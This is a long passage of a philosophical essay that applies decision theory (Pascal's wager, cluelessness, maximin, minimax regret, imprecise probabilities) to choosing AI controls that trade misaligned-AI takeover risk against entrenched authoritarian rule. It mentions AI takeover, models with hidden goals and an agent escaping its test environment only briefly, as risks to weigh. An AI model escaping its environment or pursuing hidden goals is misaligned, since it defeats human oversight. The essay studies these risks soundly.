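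Society already acts on small probabilities in other areas. According to summaries in the newsletter *Future Matters*, Gregory Lewis notes that aviation safety and asteroid defence involve risks of around one in a million, and Richard Yetter Chappell argues that even smaller probabilities should count if they rest on good evidence, such as the chance of casting the deciding vote in a very large election. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, finds it hard to dismiss mainstream efforts to protect the long-term future without also dismissing seatbelts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. But he thinks it would be naive to say that preventing extinction should come first even if the chance of success were one in a quadrillion.

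Small contributions also add up. If a million people each lower the risk by one in 100 million, together they lower it by one percentage point. If each of them ignored such a small effect, none of them would act.

Some arguments about the future do resemble the mugging, though. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour, 2021) imagines a stranger in a pub who asks Pascal to buy a drink. The stranger appeals to research on humanity's long-term future, rather than to magic, and to the minute chance that an everyday act could affect that future. An argument for an AI policy is open to the same objection if there is no good evidence that the policy would change the risk and it looks worthwhile only because the number of future lives is enormous.

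Those enormous numbers are also less certain than they look. Future Matters summarises David Thorstad's argument that a high risk of extinction is hard to reconcile with a vast expected future. If humanity faced a 20% risk in every century, it could expect to survive about four more. Removing this century's risk would add one century to that, not millions of years. The expected future is vast only if the risk later falls almost to zero, which most prominent writers on existential risk believe will happen.

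### How fanatical reasoning can justify surveillance or forbid it

Russell quotes Bostrom's 2003 estimate that the cluster of galaxies around ours could hold 10²³ people. Suppose a surveillance programme would lower the risk of extinction by one in a trillion, and extinction would prevent 10²³ lives. The programme would save 100 billion lives on average, more than twelve times the number of people alive today. By that reasoning, a government could justify recording every conversation and imprisoning anyone who studied algorithms without permission.

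The argument also sets no limit on surveillance. An official who accepted the numbers and considered only extinction could put cameras in every laboratory, then justify putting them in every home if that removed another trillionth of the risk. No harm to people now alive would be large enough to matter. Bostrom didn't draw this conclusion about surveillance, and he warned about the dangers of his imagined panopticon.

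The same premises can also rule out the programme, because a permanent tyranny could ruin humanity's long-term future too. Suppose this would be as bad as extinction, and the cameras would make it more likely by two in a trillion. On average, the programme would then lose 100 billion lives instead of saving them. The government would have to ban it, even if it also prevented a pandemic that would otherwise kill millions.

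Under the earlier rule for comparing controls, enormous stakes increase the weight of both catastrophes but not the weight of delay and other ordinary harms and expenses, so the decision depends entirely on *r* and the changes in the two risks. A government that reasons fanatically therefore ignores what it knows most about, such as the cost of inspections and the harm to people wrongly arrested, and decides by a difference of one in a trillion, which nobody can measure.

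People can easily miss this if they apply the reasoning to only one catastrophe. An advocate of controls who gives extinction near-unlimited weight but treats tyranny as an ordinary political harm will always favour more control. A critic who reverses those weights will always favour less. If both people count both catastrophes, the two considerations may or may not cancel out.

Brennan points out another danger, the optimiser's curse. If officials make rough guesses about many proposals and pick the one that scores best, they will tend to pick one whose benefits they have overestimated. The rougher the guesses, the larger the error is likely to be. A control justified only by a guess that it reduces the risk by one in a trillion is especially likely to do less good than expected.

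### What changes when both risks are above 1%?

Limiting how bad an outcome can be weakens the case for extreme surveillance. Suppose someone thinks that nothing could be more than 1,000 times as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a trillion would then be worth at most eight lives, which couldn't justify putting cameras in every home. But lowering it by one percentage point could still be worth up to 80 billion lives. People who accept this limit would still have strong reasons to support a control that substantially reduced either risk.

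A limit also tends to bring the badness ratio closer to 1, because the weights of very bad outcomes get closer together as they approach the limit. Suppose, for example, that a loss *x* times as bad as extinction gets a weight of *x*/(*x* + 1). Extinction then has a weight of 0.5. A tyranny 11 times as bad has a weight of about 0.92, so *r* falls from 11 to 1.8. A mild oligarchy a fifth as bad has a weight of about 0.17, so *r* rises from 0.2 to 0.33. In the earlier example with three levels of control, someone who expected the tyranny would now prefer moderate controls to light ones. Someone who expected the oligarchy would be indifferent between strict and moderate controls, instead of preferring strict ones.

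People who fear a regime that tortures its subjects may well reject this approach, since it gives less weight to additional suffering. Their objection is reasonable, because a million more victims don't seem to matter less when a regime already has a billion.

Ignoring tiny probabilities changes much less. If both catastrophes have a probability above 1%, any plausible cut-off leaves them in the calculation. Beckstead and Thomas note that tail discounting tends to agree with expected value when probabilities are neither very low nor very high, so it would usually favour the same controls.

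So tail discounting protects less against fanatical policies than it might seem to. It would let Pascal refuse the mugger, because the mugger's magic is so improbable. But suppose the risk of extinction is 10% and a surveillance programme lowers it by one in a trillion. The probability of extinction stays far above the cut-off, so the tiny reduction still counts. If extinction would prevent 10²³ lives, the programme is worth about 100 billion lives.

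To rule out that programme, a government would have to ignore tiny changes in a risk as well as tiny risks. But small changes can add up, and this could help a government that wanted more power. Suppose it expanded surveillance in 1,000 steps, each of which raised the risk of permanent tyranny by one in 100,000. A rule that ignored changes of that size would allow every step, and together they would raise the risk by one percentage point. To prevent this, officials would have to judge the steps as a single policy, including those nobody had proposed yet.

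## Do the two catastrophes cancel out, as the many gods objection suggests?

An official who feared only extinction could justify almost any AI control by pointing to the stakes, and a critic who feared only permanent tyranny could use the same reasoning to rule it out. Pascal's argument for believing in God faces a similar problem, called the many gods objection, because followers of rival gods can make the same argument. If the two AI catastrophes also cancelled out, governments could ignore both and decide on ordinary costs and benefits.

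### Pascal's wager

Pascal thought that reason couldn't settle whether God exists, but that everyone has to live one way or the other. In his *Pensées*, published in 1670, he therefore asked which way of living is the better bet. Wagering for God means taking up habits that encourage belief, such as going to mass. The standard decision table, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager*, puts the value of salvation at ∞ and uses *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃ for ordinary, finite values:

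| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | *f*₁ |
| Wager against God | *f*₂ | *f*₃ |

If *p* is the probability that God exists, wagering for God has an expected value of *p* × ∞ + (1 − *p*) × *f*₁, where *f*₁ is the finite payoff if God doesn't exist. This is infinite even if *p* is one in a trillion, while wagering against God has a finite expected value. The argument therefore applies to everyone except those who are certain that God doesn't exist, for whom *p* is zero.

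People have used the same reasoning about dangers, with an infinite loss in place of the infinite reward. In 1978 the philosopher Stephen Stich criticised an argument for banning all research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The argument called for a ban if there was "even the smallest possibility" of creating a bacterium that nobody could stop. Leben constructs a version for AI in *Pascal’s Artificial Intelligence Wager*. If AI destroying humanity would be an infinite loss, and is likely enough to be plausible, the risk outweighs every finite benefit of building AI.

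### Too many gods

The French philosopher Denis Diderot replied to Pascal in 1746 that "An Imam could reason just as well this way". A Muslim and a Catholic can both promise an infinite reward, and nobody can follow both religions exclusively. J. L. Mackie later extended the list to Anabaptists, Mormons and the worshippers of Kali and Odin. James Cargile showed in 1966 that the list is endless, because for every number one can imagine a god who likes contemplating that number more than anything else.

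Some imagined gods reverse Pascal's wager. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* mention Michael Martin's "perverse master", who punishes people for wagering on him and rewards those who don't. Mougin and Sober's *Betting against Pascal's Wager* (1994) accepts only one of the traditional objections, that Pascal assumed a particular theology without justifying it. The paper also considers "X-theology", on which atheists go to heaven and believers go to hell whether or not God exists. Anyone who gives X-theology some chance of being true has an infinite reason to be an atheist.

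In 2003 Alan Hájek, developing a point by Antony Duff, argued that the wager fails even with only one god. Suppose you toss a coin and wager for God only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is still infinity, so the coin toss has the same expected value as wagering outright. The same is true of any act, even going out for a hamburger, if there is a small chance that you will find religion anyway, so every act is tied for best.

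These objections could support any of three conclusions about AI. The most modest is that huge stakes on both sides are not enough to determine what to do. A bolder conclusion is that the opposing considerations cancel exactly, so people can ignore them. The boldest is that this whole form of reasoning is discredited, so nobody should base a decision on an unlikely disaster.

A medical choice shows why two catastrophic risks need not cancel out. Suppose a patient has a disease with a 20% chance of killing her, and an operation would cure it but has a 5% chance of killing her. The badness of death doesn't settle her choice, because she might die either way. But the two risks don't cancel, because the disease is four times as likely to kill her as the operation. She would be foolish to stop considering the risks of death and decide by the price of the operation instead.

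### If both catastrophes are infinitely bad

Some people would refuse to assign any finite value to human extinction or permanent tyranny. *Taking Stock of Infinite Value* (Bartha, 2007) describes a moral view of this kind, which divides outcomes into the permissible and the intolerable. On this view, no gamble with any chance of an intolerable outcome is as good as a permissible outcome.

Suppose both AI catastrophes have a value of −∞. No realistic policy reduces the chance of either to zero, so every policy has an expected value of −∞. A treaty that cut each risk to 1% would have the same expected value as a race that raised each to 40%. Expected value therefore can't rank the policies, which supports the conclusion that the stakes alone don't determine which one to choose.

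The many gods objection doesn't support exact cancellation, although Leben thinks it does. His second catastrophe is that humanity dies out because it never built the superintelligence it needed to survive other threats. If this is plausible too, he argues, the infinite losses from building AI and from not building it "cancel each other out". The ordinary benefits of AI, such as an end to poverty and disease, would then make building it the better choice.

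The arithmetic of cancelling infinite losses doesn't work. Adding any finite benefit to −∞ leaves −∞, so ending poverty can't raise the score of building AI. Cancelling would also mean subtracting one infinity from another, which is undefined. And if infinite losses did cancel whatever their probabilities, a 50% chance of extinction from building AI would cancel out a 1% chance from not building it. Leben would need an extra rule that lets finite benefits break ties, and a reason to call these two options tied.

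Doubting that anything is infinitely bad doesn't remove the problem either. If an official gives even a one-in-a-million chance to the view that extinction is infinitely bad, and uses that infinite value unadjusted, the expected value is still −∞, because one millionth of −∞ is −∞. Hájek makes this point about the wager, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it "Pascal's Revenge".

### Backing the more probable god

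When every option has infinite expected value, an obvious repair is to choose the one most likely to win the infinite prize, as George Schlesinger proposed for Pascal's wager in 1994. Critics replied that this rule was ad hoc unless it followed from a general theory of rational choice, and Bartha supplies such a theory.

He measures how good outcomes are relative to one another instead of giving each its own value. The scale runs from a bad outcome, used as a baseline, to the best possible one. To place an outcome between them, he compares it with a gamble that yields either the best outcome or the baseline. The outcome's relative utility is the chance of the best outcome at which you would find the two options equally good. For example, if you would be indifferent between a guaranteed job offer and a gamble with a 70% chance of your dream job and a 30% chance of unemployment, the relative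 utility of the offered job is 0.7.

The best outcome is infinitely better than another if you would give up the other for any chance of the best, however small. The lesser outcome then scores zero, and no calculation has to include ∞. Bartha shows that this works with all the usual assumptions behind expected utility except continuity, the assumption that for any outcome ranked between two others, some gamble between those two is exactly as good.

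In Pascal's wager, salvation scores 1 and everything earthly scores 0. If God exists with probability *p*, wagering for God scores *p*, and tossing a coin to decide whether to wager scores only half of *p*. This answers Hájek's objection that both options have the same infinite expected value. If one god has a 3% chance of existing and a rival has a 1% chance, and each offers the same reward only to its own followers, wagering on the first scores 0.03 and wagering on the second scores 0.01, so it is better to wager on the more probable god.

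The method also handles infinite losses, as Bartha shows with the example of Alex, who meets a highwayman and regards being murdered as infinitely bad. The robber may or may not be vicious, and may or may not be fit. A vicious robber will kill Alex if he co-operates, but if he runs, only a vicious robber who is fit will catch and kill him. A robber who isn't vicious won't kill him in either case. Both choices carry some chance of murder, so both have an expected value of −∞, even though running is clearly safer. If the four kinds of robber are equally likely, relative utilities give running a score of 0.75 and co-operating 0.5, which are Alex's chances of survival.

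This calculation relies on what Bartha calls the Parallax Postulate. Compared with an infinitely bad outcome, all the tolerable outcomes look about equally good, much as distant stars seem to stay fixed while the Earth moves. For example, Alex would rather lose his money than accept any extra risk of being killed to keep it.

The same method can rank the three levels of AI control from the earlier invented example. Each score below is the percentage chance of avoiding whatever counts as infinitely bad, assuming only one of the catastrophes can happen.

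| Policy | Misalignment risk | Risk of entrenched control | Score if both are equally and infinitely bad | Score if entrenched control is infinitely worse | Score if misalignment is infinitely worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light controls | 10% | 5% | 85 | 95 | 90 |
| Moderate controls | 6% | 6% | 88 | 94 | 94 |
| Strict controls | 4% | 12% | 84 | 88 | 96 |

So the policies can be ranked, but each comes first in one of the columns. If both catastrophes are equally bad, moderate controls rank first because they have the lowest combined risk. If one is infinitely worse than the other, only that one counts. Bartha similarly finds that if one god damns unbelievers and another is lenient, you should always worship the harsh one.

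That is hard to accept in the case of AI. A person who thought permanent tyranny infinitely worse than extinction would choose light controls over moderate ones to lower the risk of tyranny by one point, even though light controls raise the risk of extinction by four points. They would make the same choice if the increase were 40 points.

The Parallax Postulate is also optional, as Bartha himself says. His example is a choice between a god who offers an ordinary paradise and one who offers an infinitely better paradise. With the postulate, you should back the more probable god, but without it you may have to back the one with the better paradise, however improbable. For AI, dropping the postulate could mean preferring near-certain eternal tyranny to certain extinction for the sake of a one-in-a-trillion chance of a wonderful future, a gamble few people would want.

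Two policies can also have exactly the same combined risk. Bartha would first remove any option that is never better than another and sometimes worse. This won't break a tie between a policy that fails when alignment is hard and one that fails when officials are corrupt, since each does better in some circumstances.

The most serious objection is that relative utilities make fanatical preferences consistent but give nobody a reason to adopt them. Bartha points out that Pascal's argument doesn't persuade people who wouldn't give up everything earthly for even the smallest chance of salvation. Similarly, an official who ranked policies by the first score in the table would have to accept any ordinary hardship to lower the combined risk by one in a trillion.

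Pascal's wager was so powerful because it was supposed to work whatever the probability of God's existence. Once there are several possible gods, the probabilities matter again, and people have to argue about evidence.

### If the stakes are finite

Finite stakes make it easier to see what exact cancellation would require. Suppose each catastrophe would destroy the same amount of value, *V*. Leaving out delay and other ordinary costs, the gain from a control is

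*V* × (fall in misalignment risk − rise in entrenchment risk).

The catastrophes cancel only if the two changes in probability are equal. It isn't enough for both to be possible, equally bad, or even equally likely. For example, each could have a 10% chance without the control, and the control could still lower one risk by five percentage points and raise the other by one.

Small differences between a control's effects on the two risks matter a great deal when *V* is large. If each catastrophe would take a trillion lives, a control that lowers misalignment risk by 3 percentage points and raises entrenchment risk by 2.9 saves a billion lives on average. If it actually raises entrenchment risk by 3.1 points, a billion more lives are lost on average.

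Nobody can estimate these effects to within a tenth of a percentage point. In the survey of AI researchers, a change in wording moved the median answer from 5% to 10%, a shift 50 times as large as the imbalance here. So a small forecasting error could easily determine whether the control appears to save or lose a billion lives.

When the stakes are larger, an even smaller imbalance between the two risks is enough to matter. About 60 million people die each year, so a one-year delay to a safe superintelligence could lead to roughly that many deaths at most, if nothing else about the future changed. The table shows how large the imbalance has to be to matter as much as those deaths.

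| Lives lost in either catastrophe | Imbalance worth 60 million lives |
|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.75 percentage points |
| 1 trillion | 0.006 percentage points |
| 10²³ | 6 in 10 quadrillion |

For someone who counts only people now alive, the drop in takeover risk from safety controls and the rise in the risk of entrenched authoritarian rule could come close enough to balancing for ordinary costs to decide the matter. If trillions of future lives also count, even a tiny mismatch would outweigh those costs, so people who appeal to a vast future have the least reason to expect the catastrophes to cancel.

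Differences in badness make a match even less likely. When both changes are 3 percentage points, they cancel only if the badness ratio *r* is exactly 1. At an *r* of 1.1, the control does as much net harm as adding 0.3 percentage points of misalignment risk, or losing 3 billion lives if *V* is a trillion.

Someone could still estimate that the effects cancel on average, even though they don't actually cancel. Suppose an official thinks a control is equally likely to lower or raise the combined risk by one percentage point. The expected effect is zero, but the control will actually either save or lose 10 billion lives on average. If researchers could find out which, the government could adopt the control only when it helps, and would save an average of 5 billion more lives than by deciding without knowing. An estimate of zero is therefore a reason to look for evidence, which it wouldn't be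 if the risks actually balanced.

### When is it reasonable to assume a balance?

The philosopher Hilary Greaves asks in *Cluelessness* how anyone can choose well when most consequences of an act are unpredictable. If you stop to help an old woman across the road, you delay yourself, her and the people you both meet by a few seconds, which is enough to change which children some of them later conceive. One of those children, or their descendants, might become a murderous dictator.

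Such effects almost certainly don't cancel in the long run. Greaves compares them to a random walk, in which someone repeatedly steps left or right at random. After 100 steps the walker is on average about 8 steps from the start, and after 10,000 steps about 80. The good and bad effects of helping the woman will similarly add up to something far from zero, and probably much larger than the benefit to her.

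The possible dictators do cancel out in the expected value of helping the woman. For every story in which helping her leads to a dictator, there is an exactly matching story in which walking past her does. You have no reason to think either more likely, so you should give them equal probabilities. You can then ignore the possible dictators and help her. Greaves calls this kind of uncertainty simple cluelessness and thinks it is harmless.

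This reasoning depends on a principle of indifference, under which possibilities that the evidence doesn't distinguish get equal probabilities. The principle is unreliable if people can apply it to any list of possibilities. Suppose someone knows only that one of the two AI catastrophes will happen. If they list misalignment and entrenched control, each gets 50%. If they split misalignment into human extinction and a takeover that leaves survivors, misalignment gets two thirds. Greaves accepts that an unrestricted principle leads to contradictions, but thinks that some restricted version must be right, because ordinary reasoning and medical statistics depend on it.

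Complex cluelessness, by contrast, arises when there are some reasons to expect one act to have much better long-run effects than another, other reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves' main example is a charity that hands out mosquito nets. Preventing children's deaths changes the size of the population for generations, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population is good and that it is bad. Those arguments aren't symmetric, so being unable to weigh them is no reason to treat them as equally strong.

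A few effects of AI controls fit the simple case. Holding a licensing hearing on Tuesday rather than Monday might change who is born, and one of those people might become a tyrant. Nobody has reason to think a Tuesday hearing is more likely to lead to a tyrant than a Monday one, so officials can ignore the possibility.

The main effects of AI controls aren't symmetrical, so they don't simply cancel out. A licence requirement may give researchers more time to make AI safe, but it also creates an office that a president could capture. Swapping "with a licence" and "without a licence" would make both arguments less plausible, because without the requirement there is no office to capture and no licence for developers to wait for. Greaves lists government decisions about war, taxes and public spending as examples of complex cluelessness, and AI controls belong with them.

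Uncertainty about AI controls therefore doesn't justify assuming that their effects balance, and it may not justify any precise estimate either. Greaves explores whether people should use a range of probabilities in such cases instead of a single figure, though she isn't sure that this is right. She also notes that choosing a job or a university course has the same structure, and most people make such choices without feeling paralysed.

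*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes. That would make it harder to decide what to do about AI, but it wouldn't support the claim that the catastrophes cancel out. If equal probabilities are hard to justify even for helping someone across a road, they are no easier to justify for a law known to affect the two risks differently.

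### Where the comparison with rival gods holds

The many gods objection does show that nobody can defend or reject a control on AI by pointing to how bad one catastrophe would be. An advocate of a worldwide inspectorate has to explain how it would affect the probability of permanent tyranny, and a critic has to explain how an uncontrolled race would affect the probabilities of both tyranny and AI takeover.

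Arguments about nuclear weapons have had the same structure for decades. Leben cites Kenneth Waltz, a political scientist who argued in 1981 that nuclear weapons had helped to keep the peace between large states. If that is right, giving them up could lower the risk of nuclear war but raise the risk of a conventional world war. Leben doesn't defend Waltz's claim, but it means that opponents of nuclear weapons have to show that the world would be safer without the weapons, not just that a nuclear war would be terrible.

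The objection rules out comparing catastrophes without considering their probabilities, which both sides in the AI debate are sometimes tempted to do. It does not discredit reasoning about unlikely disasters in general. Governments compare risks on both sides whenever they approve a vaccine or decide how high to build a dam.

### Where it breaks down

The number of rival AI catastrophes is limited, unlike the number of rival gods. Pascal's defenders have tried to shorten the list of gods. Jeff Jordan would dismiss those with no tradition behind them, and William Lycan and Schlesinger argue that a perfect being is a simpler and therefore more probable hypothesis than a god with unusual preferences. Paul Saka replies that even Pascal's contemporaries knew about Judaism, Islam, several kinds of Protestantism and the religions of the Americas, and could easily imagine more.

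The list of catastrophes is easier to limit for AI, because anyone who proposes a new one has to explain how it would come about. There are still more than two, since Leben worries that humanity might need superintelligence to survive, and a war over enforcing a treaty could be a fourth catastrophe. A pause that holds back careful developers and leaves a reckless one to build the first superintelligence would even be a counterpart to the perverse master. These additions make the calculation longer, but they don't multiply without end as Cargile's gods do.

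Evidence also bears on the AI catastrophes. Pascal wrote of God's existence that "Reason can decide nothing here", and the many gods objection is strongest if he was right. But researchers can study how often governments abuse emergency powers, test models for hidden goals and try out inspections at data centres. This evidence is often weak, but even weak evidence can upset an exact balance. It suggests, for example, that publishing safety plans creates much less political danger than merging every AI project into one.

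The variety of controls is evidence that the two risks don't cancel out in general. They could cancel at every level of control only if each step towards stricter controls traded a lower risk of AI takeover for a higher risk of entrenched authoritarian rule at exactly the same rate, and nothing about licences, inspections and chip limits suggests that this happens.

Some defenders of the wager now rely on evidence too. *A Better Version of Pascal's Wager* (Rota, 2016) tries to avoid the many gods objection by arguing that a Christian life is rational for anyone who reasonably thinks Christianity at least 50% likely, since no rival religion could then be more probable. Neither side of the AI debate can usually claim a probability that high, because most published estimates put each catastrophe well below 50%. Both sides therefore have to compare how much a safety control would change each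 of two moderate risks.

The simplest form of the objection also assumes that every god offers the same infinite reward, but one AI catastrophe may be much worse than the other. Even if a control lowered the risk of AI takeover by exactly as much as it raised the risk of authoritarian rule, someone who expected a mild oligarchy would still support it, and someone who expected a cruel tyranny would oppose it.

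Governments can also combine measures against the two risks, whereas worshipping two gods gives no protection if each damns the other's followers. A government can license developers and let courts overrule the licensing office, or accept inspections while keeping the inspectors from reading private messages. Such combinations might lower both risks at once.

Such combinations differ from the coin tosses in Hájek's objection. If a government tossed a coin between strict and light controls, its misalignment risk would be 7% and its entrenchment risk 8.5%, the averages of the two policies, for a combined risk of 15.5%. Moderate controls have a combined risk of 12%, because they are a different policy with their own effects on each risk.

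## How should one choose when the probabilities cannot be agreed?

Comparing AI controls by expected value requires a probability for each catastrophe under each policy, and well-informed people give very different estimates. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can put probabilities on the possible outcomes, as in roulette, from uncertainty, where they can't. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein suggests in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024) that AI may involve uncertainty, and asks how anyone could tell whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing in such cases.

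### The precautionary principle

The best-known of these rules, the precautionary principle, comes from environmental policy. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2003) compares its mild and strong versions. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, a mild version, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage shouldn't postpone cost-effective measures just because scientists aren't yet certain. The stronger Wingspread Declaration, from a 1998 meeting of environmentalists, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a risky activity.

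In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that the precautionary principle "must be applied" to AI because losing control of AI agents would be extremely harmful and nobody can establish how likely it is. Scientists, they note, have already applied the principle to geoengineering and to research that could make pathogens more dangerous. For AI, it would mean assessing risks before taking them and avoiding experiments that might end in catastrophe. They want developers to work on "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts events but doesn't pursue goals of its own.

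Sunstein objects that the strong version of the principle "leads in no direction at all". Inaction has risks too, so the principle forbids regulation, inaction and everything in between. For AI, it forbids building a superintelligence, because a developer can't prove that it won't kill everyone, and also setting up a worldwide inspectorate, because a government can't prove that it won't turn into a tyranny. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, makes the same objection and points out that AI might either cure humanity's worst diseases or destroy humanity.

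Sunstein argues that people think the precautionary principle gives them an answer because they consider only some of the risks. They worry most about dangers that come easily to mind and overlook the side effects of regulation. Someone who has just read about an AI agent escaping its test environment may think only of AI takeover, while someone who grew up in a police state may think only of tyranny.

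Bengio considers both risks in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He worries that AI could help autocrats stay in power or even bring about an autocratic world government. He also writes that if the world could co-ordinate perfectly, everyone could avoid any experiment with a non-trivial risk of producing uncontrolled AGI. The political danger arises because some developers wouldn't co-operate and somebody would have to stop them.

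The precautionary principle is therefore more useful to a developer than to a government. A laboratory can choose to build Scientist AI instead of an agent without giving anyone new powers, but a government that requires every laboratory to do so needs inspectors and penalties, and the principle can't be used to decide how many of them would be too many.

### An example with two cases

An invented example helps compare the other rules. Unlike the earlier three-policy example, it allows for two possible worlds. In one, alignment is hard and political institutions are sound, so uncontrolled AI is the main danger. In the other, alignment is easy and institutions are fragile, so the main danger is giving officials too much power. The figures are the total risk of either catastrophe, counting the two as equally bad and leaving out the harm from delay.

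| Policy | Alignment hard, institutions sound | Alignment easy, institutions fragile |
|---|---|---|
| Light controls | 30% | 5% |
| Moderate controls | 15% | 10% |
| Strict controls | 8% | 25% |

If *p* is the probability that alignment is hard and institutions are sound, the expected risk in percentage points is 5 + 25*p* under light controls, 10 + 5*p* under moderate controls and 25 − 17*p* under strict controls. Light controls are best if *p* is below 0.25, moderate controls if it is between 0.25 and about 0.68, and strict controls if it is higher.

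People can therefore agree on a policy without agreeing on *p*, as long as they agree on which of the three ranges it falls in. Sunstein describes a similar technique called breakeven analysis. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, officials can adopt it without knowing more about the benefits.

Phillips-Robins doubts that policymakers ever lack probabilities, because every choice they make, including doing nothing, is an implicit bet. In the example, someone who chooses strict controls to minimise expected risk is acting as if *p* were at least 0.68. Sunstein replies that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but the dogs may still face real uncertainty. He is right that an implied probability isn't evidence, but it is still useful in an argument because others can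 ask an advocate of strict controls to defend a probability of at least 0.68.

### Maximin

Maximin means choosing the policy whose worst case is least bad. The worst cases in the example are 30% for light controls, 15% for moderate and 25% for strict, so someone using maximin would choose moderate controls.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates the appeal of this rule with a choice between two options. One will either pay you $100 or get you shot, and the other will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, the second seems wiser. Gardiner builds on three conditions that John Rawls set out for using maximin:

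- The chooser has no reliable probabilities.
- The chooser cares little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The other options could lead to outcomes that are hard to accept.

Gardiner adds that the threats must be realistic.

AI fits these conditions only partly. The probabilities are unreliable and the catastrophes are unacceptable, but most people care a good deal about the gains. Sunstein warns that eliminating AI's worst cases would also eliminate extraordinary benefits to health, safety and wealth.

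No available policy would eliminate those worst cases. Phillips-Robins describes a policymaker who asks which option rules out the worst possible pandemic and finds that none does. Likewise, the worst possible outcome under all three AI policies is extinction or permanent tyranny, so maximin, read strictly, ranks them equally. It favours moderate controls in the table only because the table already includes a probability of catastrophe for each case.

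The main objection to maximin is that it ignores everything except the worst case. Suppose analysts add a case in which alignment is hard and institutions are fragile, with risks of 35% under light controls, 33% under moderate and 31% under strict. Maximin now favours strict controls, because their worst case is the least bad. It favours them however unlikely the new case is, and even though the risk is 15 percentage points higher under strict controls than under moderate ones if alignment is easy. Gardiner could exclude the new case if it were unrealistic, but Phillips-Robins says that judging whether a case meets such a threshold requires a probability.

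In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, though he finds it attractive in some circumstances. In a later article, he says it makes most sense when one option has a much worse worst case than the other, their possible gains are similar, and little is lost by being cautious. The choice between light and moderate controls fits this fairly well. Moderate controls halve the worst-case risk and are at most 5 points worse than light ones.

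### Minimax regret

Regret is the difference between a policy's result and the best result any available policy would have achieved in the same case. If alignment is hard, strict controls are best at 8%, so light controls have a regret of 22 points and moderate ones 7. If alignment is easy, light controls are best at 5%, so moderate controls have a regret of 5 points and strict ones 20. Minimax regret means choosing the policy whose largest regret is smallest. The largest regret is 22 points for light controls, 7 for moderate ones and 20 for strict ones, so this rule also favours moderate controls.

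Adding the case where alignment is hard and institutions are fragile does not change the choice under minimax regret. The regrets in that case are only 4, 2 and 0 points, because the risk is high whatever the government does. This is an advantage of minimax regret over maximin, which lets such a case determine the choice of policy even though that choice hardly affects the risk.

DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022), in *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*, apply the minimax-regret rule when nobody knows which climate model is right or how much to discount costs in the distant future. The choice of discount rate is partly a moral question, so they use a range of rates. Analysts of AI controls could likewise use a range of values for the badness ratio *r*, and look for a policy with low regret whether a tyranny would be mild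 or cruel.

Minimax regret is flawed because adding an option that loses can change the choice between two others. Suppose moderate controls are politically impossible, leaving only light and strict ones. Strict controls win because their largest regret is 20 points, compared with 22 for light controls. Now suppose someone proposes no controls, with a risk of 40% if alignment is hard and 1% if it is easy. This option loses, with a largest regret of 32 points, but it lowers the best result in the easy case from 5% to 1%, which raises the largest regret of strict controls to 24 points. Light controls now win, although the risks of light and strict controls have not changed. A lobbyist could therefore change the outcome by proposing an option that has no chance of being chosen.

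### Sets of probabilities

People can also use a range of probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares such a set to a committee in which each member holds a different probability. The set can represent the disagreements within a group or one person's uncertainty. In the example, the expected risks are:

| Probability that alignment is hard and institutions are sound | Light controls | Moderate controls | Strict controls |
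|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.5% | 10.5% | 23.3% |
| 0.3 | 12.5% | 11.5% | 19.9% |
| 0.6 | 20% | 13% | 14.8% |
| 0.8 | 25% | 14% | 11.4% |

If the committee members' probabilities for the hard case range from 0.3 to 0.6, moderate controls are the best choice under every member's estimate. The members can therefore agree on policy even though some think the hard case is twice as likely as others do.

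If the probabilities range from 0.1 to 0.8, light controls are better at probabilities near the bottom of the range and strict controls are better near the top. *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* explains a rule called maximality, under which you prefer one option to another only if it is better by every probability in the set. You may choose any option that no other option beats in this way, so here the rule permits all three policies.

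Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, compares maximality with several alternatives. E-admissibility permits only options that are best under at least one probability in the set, but all three policies pass that test too. Γ-maximin (gamma-maximin) compares the worst expected result for each option, which is 25% for light controls, 14% for moderate and 23.3% for strict, so it favours moderate controls. Γ-maximax compares the best expected results and favours light controls, at 7.5%. The choice between Γ-maximin and Γ-maximax is a choice between pessimism and optimism, which the probabilities don't determine.

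Critics say that using sets of probabilities leads to paralysis. Defenders reply that if the evidence doesn't favour one option, a theory shouldn't rank one above the others. A more serious problem arises when people make several decisions in a row, as the philosopher Adam Elga showed with a pair of bets. Suppose a licensing law would lower the total risk by 3 points if alignment is hard and raise it by 2 if alignment is easy. A law giving more people access to the best models would raise the risk by 2 points if alignment is hard and lower it by 3 if alignment is easy. With probabilities from 0.1 to 0.8, the committee can't rank either law against doing nothing, so it may reject both. But if the effects add up, passing both would lower the risk by 1 point in either case. Some rules for sets of probabilities forbid rejecting both, though philosophers dispute whether those rules work well elsewhere.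 A legislature can avoid the problem by voting on the two laws together.

Another approach, called robust satisficing, is to look for a policy that is good enough across a wide range of assumptions. Engineers and policy analysts often recommend it, and *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) examines it. If a government would tolerate an expected risk of up to 15%, moderate controls are good enough for every probability from 0.1 to 0.8, light controls only up to 0.4, and strict controls only from about 0.59.

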